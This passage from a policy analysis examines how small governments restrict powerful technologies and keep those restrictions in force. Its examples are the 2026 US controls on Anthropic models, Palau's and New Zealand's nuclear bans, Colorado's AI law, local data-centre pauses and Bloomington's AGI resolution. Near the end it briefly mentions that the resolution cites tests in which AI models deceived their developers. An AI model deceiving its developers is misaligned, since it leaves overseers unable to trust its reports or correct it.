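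The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after it imposed them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day for users everywhere. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 after the government approved them on June 26, while foreign partners had to wait at least until July 1. In return for the controls being lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

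Businesses in Australia and New Zealand suddenly lost tools they had expected to use, according to *A/NZ's Anthropic sovereignty wake-up call* (Wright, 2026). The most awkward case may have been that of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, which had just gained special access to Mythos, according to an opinion article in B2B News. The article does not establish whether the centre lost that access. It presumably did if it was using Mythos 5, but the order did not cover an earlier version, Mythos Preview.

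The size of New Zealand's technology sector gives a rough ceiling on the cost of such a cut. According to the same article, the sector contributed NZ$23.8 billion to the country's economy in 2025. If the whole sector lost 6.4 percent of its output, as Italian programmers did on GitHub during the ChatGPT ban, eighteen days would cost about NZ$75 million and a full year about NZ$1.5 billion. The actual loss in June was surely far smaller, because people could fall back on Anthropic's older models and on its competitors. A longer cut that covered every American developer could cost more than NZ$1.5 billion a year, since businesses outside the technology sector now use AI too.

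### Cutting off a single country

The June order was not retaliation, because no foreign government had provoked it and American customers lost access too. Some European lawmakers still described it as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. France referred to the shutdown when it announced another €655 million for its own AI industry (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026, *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*).

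An order against one country would be easier to carry out, because a developer can block users by location, as OpenAI did in Italy. It would also be easier to sustain politically, because Americans would keep the product and have no reason to complain to their government, and the developer would lose sales in only one country, whereas Anthropic lost them worldwide. Cutting off New Zealand, for example, would cost a developer around 0.2 percent of its revenue.

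Washington may not need an order to cut off a country's access. Axios reported that in the same month, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. If a government controls who is on such a list, it can leave out a country that has annoyed it without announcing a penalty.

Companies sometimes hold products back on their own. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the European Union two months later than in most of the world, following questions from Ireland's regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-and-text models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A small country would probably wait longer, because developers have less reason to hire lawyers for it.

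However, losing American models would do less harm because Chinese companies also make good ones. By the middle of 2026, they were publishing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers fell back on in June. A country that lost American access could run those models on local computers if it already had the chips. It would then be using models some months behind the best, and would face any disadvantages of depending on China. The nuclear record has no equivalent, because New Zealand did not use American warheads and could refuse them without losing anything it used, whereas a country that restricts AI usually also wants to use it.

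A country that bans the most capable models because it considers them dangerous may still want to use other AI. Losing access to the banned models is no penalty. A cutoff hurts the country only if it also covers ordinary models.

### When a restriction pays for itself

A government that restricts AI in order to make the world safer can compare the cost with the benefit. Let C be what the restriction costs the country, retaliation included, and let S be the country's stake, meaning what it would lose in the catastrophe it fears. If the restriction lowers the probability of that catastrophe by r, the country's expected gain is r × S. The restriction pays only if

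r > C ÷ S

The figures below are illustrative. New Zealand's transport planners value preventing one death at NZ$12.5 million. At that value, a catastrophe that killed all 5.3 million people in the country would cost about NZ$66 trillion.

| Cost to New Zealand | Amount | Cut in world risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the abandoned digital tax | NZ$146 million | 1 in 450,000 |
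| One year of lost AI, on the Italian estimate | NZ$1.5 billion | 1 in 44,000 |
| One percent of national output for ten years | NZ$43 billion | 1 in 1,500 |

These thresholds look low because the stake is enormous, but a small country can do very little to meet them. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 5 percent and each country's share of that risk matches its share of the world's data centres. New Zealand has about 0.15 percent. If it barred AI from all of its data centres and companies rebuilt 90 percent of that capacity elsewhere, world risk would fall by 5% × 0.15% × 10%, or about 1 in 133,000. That reduction would be worth about NZ$500 million to New Zealand. On these assumptions, the ban would be worth a penalty the size of the digital tax but not the loss of AI for a year.

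Even 1 in 133,000 is too high an estimate. New Zealand has no frontier developer, so closing its data centres today would remove much less than a proportional share of the risk, and perhaps none. A training ban that stops no training has an r of zero, so any retaliation would outweigh its benefit. The value of r could be negative if the work moved to a country with weaker safety rules.

A change of 1 in 133,000 in the probability of a catastrophe is too small to measure, so this calculation cannot show that a cheap ban is worthwhile. It is more useful for ruling out expensive bans. To justify an expected loss of 1 percent of output for a decade, a government would have to believe that its rule cut world risk by more than 1 in 1,500. On the assumptions above, even stopping all AI computing in New Zealand, with none of it rebuilt elsewhere, would cut the risk by only 1 in 13,000.

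Retaliation is uncertain, so C should be the expected cost. A one-in-ten chance of the NZ$450 million tariff would add NZ$45 million a year to C. S so far counts only New Zealanders, and the world has about 1,500 times as many people. A government that valued foreigners' lives as highly as its own citizens' would need only one 1,500th of the cut in risk to justify the same cost. Most governments do not value them equally, so each does less about shared dangers than all of them together would want.

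### Benefits at home

Not every benefit of a restriction depends on world risk. If the country gains B in other ways, the condition becomes

r > (C − B) ÷ S

When B is at least as large as C, the restriction is worthwhile even if it has no effect on the wider danger. New Zealand's ban gave its people some of these benefits immediately. Foreign navies could no longer moor nuclear-powered ships near central Auckland, and people who thought hosting nuclear ships would make the city a target could stop worrying.

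Restrictions on AI products have also brought direct gains. Italians got a way to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's training. Women in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines got promises that Grok would stop producing sexual images of them. Neither gain required anyone to believe that AI threatens the world, and governments and voters can check whether people have received them.

The local benefits of restriction are easiest to price for data centres. The planned Southland site would use about 6 percent of New Zealand's electricity. If that demand would raise the price for everyone else by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, again an illustrative figure, refusing the site would save other customers about NZ$190 million a year, more than the digital tax would have raised.

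But most of the NZ$190 million would go to electricity generators, and the state owns just over half of three of the largest. For the country as a whole, it is largely a transfer from customers to shareholders and taxpayers, so only a small part belongs in B. A household deciding how to vote would reasonably count all of its own share, which helps explain why local data-centre bans win votes that a national cost-benefit study might not support.

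## Keeping a restriction in force under pressure

A household that pays less for electricity because its council refused a data centre has a reason to defend that refusal at the next election. Many restrictions have no such defenders, and a capability holder that loses one vote can usually ask for another. In the 1980s, Palau and New Zealand both had nuclear bans that conflicted with the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. Palau's ban was in its constitution and took a three-quarters vote to override, while New Zealand's was an ordinary Act that any government with a majority could repeal. Palau nevertheless gave way in 1993, and New Zealand's Act is still law.

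### Palau's three-quarters rule

Delegates wrote Palau's constitution between January 28 and April 2, 1979, while the United States still administered the islands for the United Nations. Palauans remembered the 1944 battles there between American and Japanese forces. They also knew what American nuclear tests had done to the Marshall Islands, which belonged to the same trust territory.

Palau's constitution lets the government hand over defence or foreign affairs to another country by treaty. But a treaty that allows the "use, testing, storage or disposal" of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons needs three-quarters of the votes cast in a referendum. About 92 percent of voters approved the constitution in July 1979. The United States objected to it, and that October voters rejected a revised draft with weaker nuclear clauses. In July 1980, 78 percent approved the original again, and it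 took effect on January 1, 1981.

The clause soon conflicted with the Compact of Free Association, a treaty that would give Palau self-government and American funding and put the United States in charge of its defence. The Compact barred the United States from using, testing or storing nuclear weapons in Palau. But it also let American ships and aircraft operate there without confirming or denying that they carried any, according to *U.S. Trust Territory* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In September 1986 Palau's Supreme Court held that this right of transit needed the three-quarters vote. A lawyer for the plaintiffs sent the ruling to the United Nations, noting that three sections of the Compact violated the constitution's nuclear clauses.

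### Ten votes in eleven years

Palauans voted on the Compact eight times and on the three-quarters rule twice.

| Date | Question | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Compact | 62.1% | Short of 75% |
| September 1984 | Compact | 67.1% | Short of 75% |
| February 1986 | Compact | 72.2% | Short of 75% |
| December 1986 | Compact | 66.0% | Short of 75% |
| June 1987 | Compact | 67.6% | Short of 75% |
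| August 4, 1987 | Simple majority for the Compact | 73.3% | Passed, but a court annulled it |
| August 21, 1987 | Compact | 73.0% | Short of 75% |
| February 1990 | Compact | 60.8% | Short of 75% |
| November 1992 | Simple majority for the Compact | 62.4% | Passed |
| November 1993 | Compact | 68.4% | Passed |

A majority of Palau's voters favoured the Compact every time. In August 1987 it would have reached the required three-quarters if 160 opponents had voted the other way. It passed in 1993 because Palau had lowered the threshold, even though it received only 5,081 votes, almost 900 fewer than in August 1987.

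These majorities are weak evidence of what Palauans thought of nuclear weapons, because the Compact combined nuclear transit with self-government and aid. Many opponents also had other main concerns. Eight legislators who opposed the Compact told GAO that it offered too little money and no guarantee of a fair price for land the US military might take. They said they could support a more generous version.

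### The summer of 1987

American money supplied more than 60 percent of Palau's public revenue. President Lazarus Salii expected his government to be about $5 million short in 1987 without the Compact. It deferred a fifth of its employees' pay and asked families to bring hospital patients their meals. After the June vote failed, it sent home more than 900 of about 1,350 employees without pay until October, and the schools stayed closed.

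About 500 of these workers marched on the legislature on July 7, and some camped there until the end of September. On July 19 the legislature passed a bill for a referendum that would let a simple majority approve the Compact. Several opponents told GAO they had supported the bill out of fear. One legislator's house burned down, and in September three government employees shot at the home of the Speaker. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, describes political tension over the Compact before the assassination of Palau's first president, Haruo Remeliik, in June 1985.

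Thirty-eight women sued to challenge the August referendums. Before the hearing, men drove past one plaintiff's home in a black-draped bus with signs reading "Black September" and "Rest in Peace". The night before the hearing, a gunman killed the father of an activist who had helped the women. The women withdrew the case, although eleven of the twelve who spoke to GAO said they thought they were only signing a request for a postponement. The judge suspected intimidation and left them a way to reopen the case.

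GAO concluded that the cash shortage was real. But the government still put $500,000 into a certificate of deposit that July, and Salii's office paid the chairman of the protesting workers more than $10,000 from an account it ran. UN observers, however, found that Palauans had voted freely and in secret.

The US Interior Department kept its funding at the same level, declined to cover the shortfall and treated the violence as a matter for Palau's own police. The United States applied pressure mainly by waiting. It did not need to threaten a cut, because the Compact already included extra money that Palau could get by approving the treaty.

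### How the rule came undone

The women reopened their case in 1988, and the Supreme Court annulled the referendum that had lowered the threshold. The constitution required three-quarters of the members of each house to propose such an amendment, which meant 12 of 16 delegates in the House. The bill had received nine votes there, including three abstentions that the House counted as support.

Article XIV of the constitution, reproduced in concon.info's *Republic of Palau*, also lets a quarter of registered voters propose an amendment by petition. The amendment then needs a majority of votes nationally and approval in three-quarters of Palau's states. A ballot initiative in November 1992 met these conditions with 62.4 percent of the vote. The drafters had set a high threshold for lifting the ban but had given that threshold weaker protection against amendment.

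Palau's legislature tried to get something in return for the change by forbidding another vote on the Compact until the United States gave a "favorable response" to the modifications Palau wanted. In May 1993 Secretary of State Warren Christopher affirmed existing American commitments on land, funding, a new road and nuclear matters in a letter. The legislature accepted this as favourable and called the vote.

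Some opponents went back to court, arguing that repeated votes and American economic pressure amounted to coercion. In *Wong v Nakamura* (1994), the Supreme Court of Palau rejected the claim because the opponents had produced no evidence that any voter had given in to coercion. Their lawyer had conceded that he could not prove it. The Compact entered into force on October 1, 1994.

### What Palau gave up and what it received

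Palau gave the United States full authority over its defence for 50 years and agreed to keep out other countries' forces unless Washington approved them. It also agreed to provide land for military use within 60 days of a request. The areas named in advance included about 65 acres beside the airfield and 40 acres in and around Malakal harbour. The United States could send ships and aircraft through with nuclear weapons aboard without telling anyone in Palau.

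In return, Palau received self-government, American protection, a 53-mile road and about $450 million in aid (Christian Science Monitor, *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory*). The aid came to roughly $28,000 per resident, most of it paid over fifteen years. The United States also promised to clean up any nuclear or toxic accident in Palau's waters.

Palau kept part of its restriction. The Compact still forbids the United States to store, test or use nuclear weapons there. The 1992 amendment applied only to the Compact, so the three-quarters rule still covers any other treaty and remains in Article II of the constitution (Constitute Project, *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*). Palau also held out through the years when the right of transit mattered most. By 1993 that right had lost much of its practical importance, because the United States had taken nuclear weapons off its surface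 ships.

### How New Zealand's opposition changed its mind

New Zealand's National Party opposed the 1987 Act and wanted the American alliance back. The public was more divided than the law's later reputation suggests. A 1986 poll for the government's Defence Committee of Enquiry found that 92 percent of New Zealanders opposed nuclear weapons in the country and 69 percent opposed visits by nuclear-armed ships. But when pollsters made people choose between an alliance with ship visits and no alliance, a narrow majority chose the alliance.

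National lost the 1987 election. In March 1990, with another election approaching, its leader Jim Bolger announced that the party would keep the law. National won easily that October. It then appointed a committee of experts to study the safety of nuclear-powered ships, which reported in 1992 that the danger was very small. The government kept the ban on nuclear propulsion even though this finding had weakened the official safety argument for it.

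In 2004 National's leader, Don Brash, reportedly told visiting American senators that the ban would be "gone by lunchtime" if his party were in power. Labour used the remark against him in the 2005 election, which National narrowly lost. Brash's successor, John Key, promised to leave the law as it was and won in 2008.

National politicians therefore had good electoral reasons to leave the Act alone. This protection differs in kind from Palau's. Parliament could repeal the Act quickly with a majority of one, but a party that proposed repeal would risk losing votes over a policy that few of its supporters cared about changing.

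### The argument returns in 2026

New Zealand's ban on nuclear propulsion has become more awkward since Australia, its closest ally, decided to buy nuclear-powered submarines, which could not enter New Zealand's ports. Around the start of June 2026 the defence minister raised the question of nuclear propulsion, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon refused to reopen the policy. NBR's *Nuclear-free New Zealand, corporate lobbying, postnatal care* (2026) listed the subject among the government's "fires of its own making" that week.

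Luxon had little to gain from the argument. The election was five months away, and his party voted on his leadership in April and again in August, according to Associated Press (2026).

American officials kept raising New Zealand's nuclear-free policy. The new US ambassador said it was not for him to change New Zealand's laws, but that he would like the chance to work on the policy (Otago Daily Times, *US ambassador targets nuclear-free policy*, 2026). In September Foreign Minister Winston Peters said the policy had strengthened national identity but had also had costs (Oliver, *Not without costs*, 2026).

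The November election has not settled the matter. Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported that final results on November 27 left the outgoing coalition without a majority, so it needs the centrist Opportunity Party to govern. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) raised the possibility of another election. In early December Luxon was still caretaker prime minister, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year. The Act is unchanged, and no bloc has the votes to amend it alone.

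### Ways to protect a rule

| Method | Example | Who can end the restriction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Palau's constitution | Three-quarters of voters, unless an amendment lowers the threshold | An amendment may be easier to pass |
| Ordinary statute with cross-party support | New Zealand's 1987 Act | A majority in Parliament | Protection lasts only while voters care |
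| Repeal by popular vote only | Monterey Park's data centre ban | A majority of the city's voters | State law can override it |

A supermajority requirement has the most obvious legal force, but it does not stop a capability holder from trying again. If each vote independently has a 10 percent chance of lifting a ban, the ban has only a 43 percent chance of surviving eight votes. Palau held four votes on the Compact in the eighteen months to August 1987. A minimum interval of four years between votes would have allowed about three from 1983 to 1993, and would have made a furlough or a march much less useful for forcing another vote.

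Monterey Park's method prevents the city council from weakening a ban on its own. Oklahoma City's council granted new exemptions within four weeks of its moratorium, but developers in Monterey Park would have to persuade the public. If turnout matched that of June 2026, about 4,480 people who supported the ban would have to change sides to overturn it. That is a lot in a city of 62,000, but a wealthy developer can pay for several campaigns.

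Making a rule hard to repeal also raises a democratic objection, because today's majority limits what a later one can do. In 2022 New Zealand's Parliament voted to require a 60 percent majority for any future privatisation of water services. Constitutional lawyers objected to using this kind of protection for an ordinary policy, and the government removed it within weeks. The objection is stronger for AI, because officials may find within a few years that a rule covers harmless models or misses dangerous ones. A legislature could partly meet this objection by entrenching the duty to restrict dangerous models and letting a regulator set the computing threshold.

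But the regulator could then weaken the rule without a vote, as Kobe's port officials did when they admitted the *Warrior* without a certificate.

### Colorado rewrites its AI law

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination shows how a state can lose a binding AI rule without a court striking it down, although the law did not restrict the training of advanced AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, while urging legislators to improve it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. The delay gave opponents more than twenty months to change the law before anyone had to comply.

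Technology companies, investors and other employers complained about the costs of Colorado's AI law, particularly for small firms. Consumer and labour groups defended it. An attempt at compromise failed in May 2025. That August, Governor Jared Polis called a special session, mainly to repair the state budget, and put the AI law on its agenda. Legislators could not agree on a rewrite, so they delayed the law until June 30, 2026.

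On May 14, 2026, five weeks after xAI sued, Colorado replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The attorney general scheduled an October 26 hearing on detailed rules, but enforcement was still on hold earlier that month because of xAI's lawsuit (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The new law takes effect in January, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original.

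| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and users | None |
| Regular impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system helps make a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state moved its attention from the technology to its real-world results. That is partly right, since someone who is refused a mortgage will still be able to ask why. But the new law drops the 2024 requirement that companies look for bias before it hurts anyone, so an applicant has to suspect it afterwards. If legislators weakened a law on dangerous models in the same way, companies would still have to report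 accidents but would no longer have a duty to prevent them.

The delay also meant that no Coloradan had yet received an explanation or avoided a biased decision because of the law, so nobody could point to a benefit that repeal would take away. By contrast, New Zealanders had seen American warships stay away for two years before their ban became law. A legislature that wants an AI rule to last should probably let at least some of it take effect quickly, as California did with SB 53, which came into force three months after Newsom signed it.

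Other states were still passing AI laws while Colorado retreated. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois faced the same hostile administration in Washington as Colorado, but its law requires a few large developers to provide documents they mostly write already, while Colorado's law affected banks, hospitals and employers across the state. That probably explains more of the difference in outcome than the skill of either legislature.

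### Does money matter more than legal form?

Whether a ban survives depends on the share of votes the law requires to lift it and the share of voters or legislators who want it lifted. Financial dependence on the capability holder can increase the number who want it lifted.

Between 61 and 73 percent of Palau's voters supported the Compact, which would have passed in February 1983 under a simple majority rule. The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia were also under American administration and relied heavily on American money, but neither had Palau's three-quarters rule. Both approved their compacts in 1983, and these took effect in 1986, eight years before Palau's. According to the Habele Institute, the dispute also delayed the formal end of the UN trusteeship for the other islands until December 1990.

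Dependence therefore seems to explain the direction Palau moved, and legal form explains how long it took. The evidence is not conclusive, because Palauans also wanted self-government and some would have voted for the Compact without the aid. But the furlough shows how hard it is to hold out when the other side's money pays most of the government's wages.

New Zealand received no American aid, so its voters could keep the ban on nuclear ships without losing their pay. The country still backed down over the French prisoners and the digital tax, but voters cared less about those issues.

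Colorado fits the explanation less well. Its budget did not depend on xAI or any other developer. The opposition came largely from employers inside the state, who would have borne the cost of the law, and few voters were paying attention. The federal government had also threatened to withhold broadband money, but the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the law. Weak public support can be enough to lose a restriction, even when a government does not depend on one capability holder.

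Towns that host data centres could quickly come to depend on the tax revenue. At the tax rate expected in Monterey Park, a 280-megawatt data centre, the size planned in Southland, would pay about $28 million a year. In a town of 1,000 people, that would be $28,000 per resident each year, roughly as much as the Compact brought each Palauan in total. Most towns would negotiate a smaller payment, and some of the money would go to schools or the county. But even a tenth of the full amount could pay for much of a small town's budget, and the council would then have to weigh any new restriction on AI against its own employees' wages.

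## Whether other governments follow

Even a restriction that lasts covers only the territory of the government that passed it, so its supporters usually hope that others will copy it. By rough calculation, barring AI from New Zealand's data centres would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by only about a third of the amount needed to justify losing AI for a year. The benefit would roughly match the loss if New Zealand's example led two more countries, each with as much computing capacity, to pass the same ban. Justifying a loss of 1 percent of output for ten years would take about 86 such countries, which together with New Zealand would hold about 13 percent of the world's data-centre capacity.

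Governments that would have acted anyway do not count in this sum, and it is hard to tell which ones those are.

### How a rule spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the spread of norms into three stages. In the first, norm emergence, campaigners and a few governments try to persuade other governments. In the second, a cascade, governments join quickly, often without much demand at home, because they want to be seen as respectable. In the last, internalisation, people take the norm for granted, as they now do with women's right to vote in most countries.

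Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's states have adopted a rule. Those states must also include some critical ones, without which the rule cannot achieve its purpose. For the ban on landmines, these were countries that made or used mines. For a ban on training advanced AI, they would be the United States and China.

Governments copy one another for several reasons. Officials may learn from seeing a rule work elsewhere, or may imitate a larger or more admired government. They also watch the governments they compete with, because a strict rule may drive business to a neighboring jurisdiction. A government may also give in to pressure from a stronger one. Small governments can rarely apply pressure, so they depend mostly on learning, imitation and competition, and competition often works against them.

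In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied antismoking rules in 675 American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found that learning from earlier adopters, economic competition, imitation of bigger cities and coercion by state governments all influenced whether cities adopted the rules. The effect of imitation faded fastest. People notice the difference in a smoke-free restaurant, but a town that bans AI training has no similarly visible local benefit to show its neighbours.

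### No ally closed its ports

No other ally of the United States turned away warships for refusing to say what they carried. Denmark came closest in April 1988, when its parliament voted that the government must tell every visiting warship that Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain objected, and the prime minister, Poul Schlüter, called an election over the issue. His next government told allies about the policy in general terms and asked nothing of individual ships.

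The Philippines' 1987 constitution commits the country to a policy of "freedom from nuclear weapons in its territory". In June 1988 its Senate passed a bill to enforce this policy and also apply it to visiting ships, but the House never passed it. That October the government agreed with Washington that port visits did not count as storing weapons.

This could mean that the American penalties deterred other allies, as officials had intended. But Denmark, Norway and Japan already had policies against nuclear weapons that they enforced loosely, and their governments had little desire to start a dispute. New Zealand wasn't encouraging other countries to follow it either. Prime Minister David Lange often said the policy was not for export, partly to calm the Americans.

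Some Pacific islands kept ships out, but the earliest was not following New Zealand's example. Vanuatu, which was not an American ally, turned away US warships in 1982, three years before New Zealand refused the *Buchanan*.

### Treaties that left the ports open

Six months after New Zealand refused entry to the *Buchanan*, its neighbours had a chance to adopt the same rule. On August 6, 1985, eight members of the South Pacific Forum signed the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone across much of the South Pacific. The treaty bars its members from making, acquiring or testing nuclear weapons, and from letting anyone station them on their territory.

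Under Article 5, each member makes its own choice about port calls by foreign ships and landings by foreign aircraft. Australia, which had revived the idea of a zone in 1983, wanted to keep its alliance and the visits by American ships. Both New Zealand and Australia could therefore sign without changing their policies. Vanuatu thought the treaty too weak and did not sign for ten years.

The later treaties for Southeast Asia (1995), Africa (1996) and Central Asia (2006) copied Australia's compromise by letting each member decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft. Nuclear-free zones now cover more than a hundred countries. But the movement began before New Zealand's ban, with the 1967 treaty for Latin America, and the zones that followed the ban did not adopt its rule against visits by nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships.

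The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further, barring members from having nuclear weapons, threatening to use them or allowing anyone to station them on their territory. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt it, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. Some governments also wanted to ban transit, but the final text does not mention it.

More than seventy countries, over a third of the UN's members, have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. The treaty doesn't mention the transit of nuclear weapons, which makes it easier for American allies such as Thailand and the Philippines to belong. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm can start to spread rapidly once about a third of states, including critical ones, adopt it. The treaty has passed one-third without any critical state, and the norm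 hasn't spread to the governments that own the weapons. A treaty on advanced AI that seventy governments signed without the United States or China could end up in the same position.

### The Christchurch Call

New Zealanders who want their country to lead on AI tend to cite a newer precedent, the Christchurch Call. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Two months later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Call, a set of promises to remove terrorist and violent extremist content from the internet. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies supported it at the start, and the United States joined in 2021.

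Lensen, Plaut and colleagues (2026), in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, argue that New Zealand could gather like-minded governments again, and that its reputation for integrity and independence would help. They want companies to watermark what their models produce, audit the models for bias and report their environmental impact, and they want people to oversee the systems. Gillespie (2026), in *Prioritise the greatest risks*, offers three principles for New Zealand's position on global AI risk.

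The Call did bring companies and governments together unusually fast. The companies turned an industry forum on terrorist content into an independent organisation and agreed on how to respond when someone broadcasts an attack. When a gunman in Buffalo, New York, livestreamed his attack in 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off within two minutes, though copies still spread. Companies had been building response systems before 2019, so the Call was not the only reason for the quick response.

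The Call is a weak precedent for restricting advanced AI, however. It is voluntary, and it asked companies to remove material that most of their users and advertisers did not want. France, a much larger country, co-led it. Companies that agreed to stop training the most capable models would be giving up the product they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build. Watermarks and audits, the kind of measures Lensen and colleagues mostly ask for, would be easier to agree on.

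### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Small states have more experience seeking binding rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments, who called for a binding treaty. That December the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for its first resolution on the subject, which Austria had put forward. Costa Rica and Austria each have fewer than ten million people.

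The resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, but a treaty is still some way off. The countries building the weapons have been the hardest to persuade. Russia voted against the 2023 resolution, and the United States voted for it but opposed a later one in 2025. A separate UN group has discussed autonomous weapons for years, but it works by consensus, so one military power can block a decision.

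New Zealand has supported new international rules on autonomous weapons since 2021 while taking a softer line on other military AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the government told the UN that its defence force intends to use AI and to remain able to operate alongside its partners. In 2024 it joined a non-binding, American-led declaration on responsible military AI. New Zealand gave up exercises with the US Navy in the 1980s to keep its ban on nuclear ships, and the government has chosen a position on military AI that avoids such a choice.

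The submission does hold to one older commitment. New Zealand wants people to keep meaningful control over nuclear weapons until there are none left.

### Nuclear-free towns

Thousands of local governments declared themselves nuclear-free in the hope that, if enough did so, their national governments would follow.

| Country | Local nuclear-free zones | National policy |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | More than 80 by the 1984 election, with roughly 60 percent of the population | Ships ban from 1984, and a law in 1987 |
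| Britain | More than 150 during the 1980s | Kept its own nuclear weapons and accepted American cruise missiles in 1983 |
| Japan | More than 1,600, or about nine in ten local governments | Has officially barred nuclear weapons since 1967, but relies on American ones for protection and has not joined the 2017 treaty |
| United States | More than 160 by 1988 | Kept its weapons and sued Oakland |

Of the four countries, only New Zealand changed its policy in the way the towns wanted soon after they acted. The local zones probably helped, because Labour candidates in 1984 could see that most voters lived in places that had declared their opposition to nuclear weapons. But the peace movement behind the zones was also lobbying Labour directly, and the party had opposed nuclear ships well before most of the councils voted, so it would probably have had much the same policy without the zones.

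Japan's official ban came before most of its local declarations, so they cannot have caused it. They may have made the ban harder to abandon, and Kobe's certificate rule shows that a city could go further than the national government wanted.

British councils disrupted the country's planning for nuclear war but had no effect on its weapons. In 1982 around twenty of the 54 county councils refused to take part in Hard Rock, a national civil defence exercise. The government needed their staff, so it called the exercise off. The next year ministers responded with regulations that obliged councils to make civil defence preparations.

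### Bans on police face recognition

Bans on government use of face recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces, have spread faster than any other local restriction on an AI product so far. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to bar its police and other departments from using the software. Somerville, Massachusetts, did the same within weeks, and Oakland followed that summer. Boston, Portland and Minneapolis had passed bans by early 2021, and Maine passed a statewide law that year. By then, around twenty local governments had some form of ban.

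The bans were easy to copy because each covered the city's own staff and purchases, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigned for them, supplied arguments and model language. The protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 also made many councils want to restrict their police. Several cities were probably responding to the campaign and the protests as much as to San Francisco.

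Some of the bans did not last. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, then allowed it again under new conditions in 2022. New Orleans loosened its ban the same year, as murders rose. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Congress never passed a national moratorium.

Police also found ways around the bans that remained. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. These requests moved banned searches to other jurisdictions on a small scale, and each took only an email.

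### Data-centre pauses

Pauses on data centres have since spread much further. In June 2026 Gizmodo cited a tracker run by the hedge fund Interconnected Capital that had counted 111 local moratoriums, of which 77 were still active and the rest had ended.

Competition may explain part of the spread. Towns usually compete to attract investment, but a town that expects noise and higher electricity bills has a reason to adopt a pause when its neighbour does, so that developers turned away there don't come to it instead. Pauses can spread this way even if no council thinks another's pause was a good idea. They can also end as quickly. Minneapolis's moratorium ended in November with no new rules in place, because the council could not override the mayor's veto of a data-centre ordinance (McBride (2026), in *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*).

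### Copied state bills

American legislators often copy one another's bills. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared the text of bills across the country and found at least 10,000 in eight years that came almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law. Rules against restricting AI also spread this way. Most right-to-compute bills, for example, follow ALEC's model.

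Colorado's 2024 AI law had a similar origin. It closely resembled a bill by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who led a working group of legislators from many states. Connecticut's bill died that year after the governor opposed it. Virginia's legislature passed a comparable bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. That left Colorado with the only broad law of its kind, which it later replaced.

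California's SB 53 has spread further, with versions in New York and Illinois. All three apply mainly to a few large developers, while the Connecticut draft also put duties on banks, employers and hospitals. New York dropped its stricter terms to match California's. The version that spread was the one developers could accept, much as the South Pacific's treaty spread in the form that suited the US Navy.

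### Bloomington, Indiana

Bloomington, a university city in Indiana, made the clearest local attempt to start a movement against the most dangerous AI. On June 10, 2026, its council voted 9–0 for a resolution on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and then surpasses people at every kind of thinking.

Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mostly gives reasons for concern. It cites experts who expect AGI within a few years, tests in which models deceived their developers, and Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate. Some of the evidence is old, such as the figure that the computing used in training doubles every 3.4 months, which comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis.

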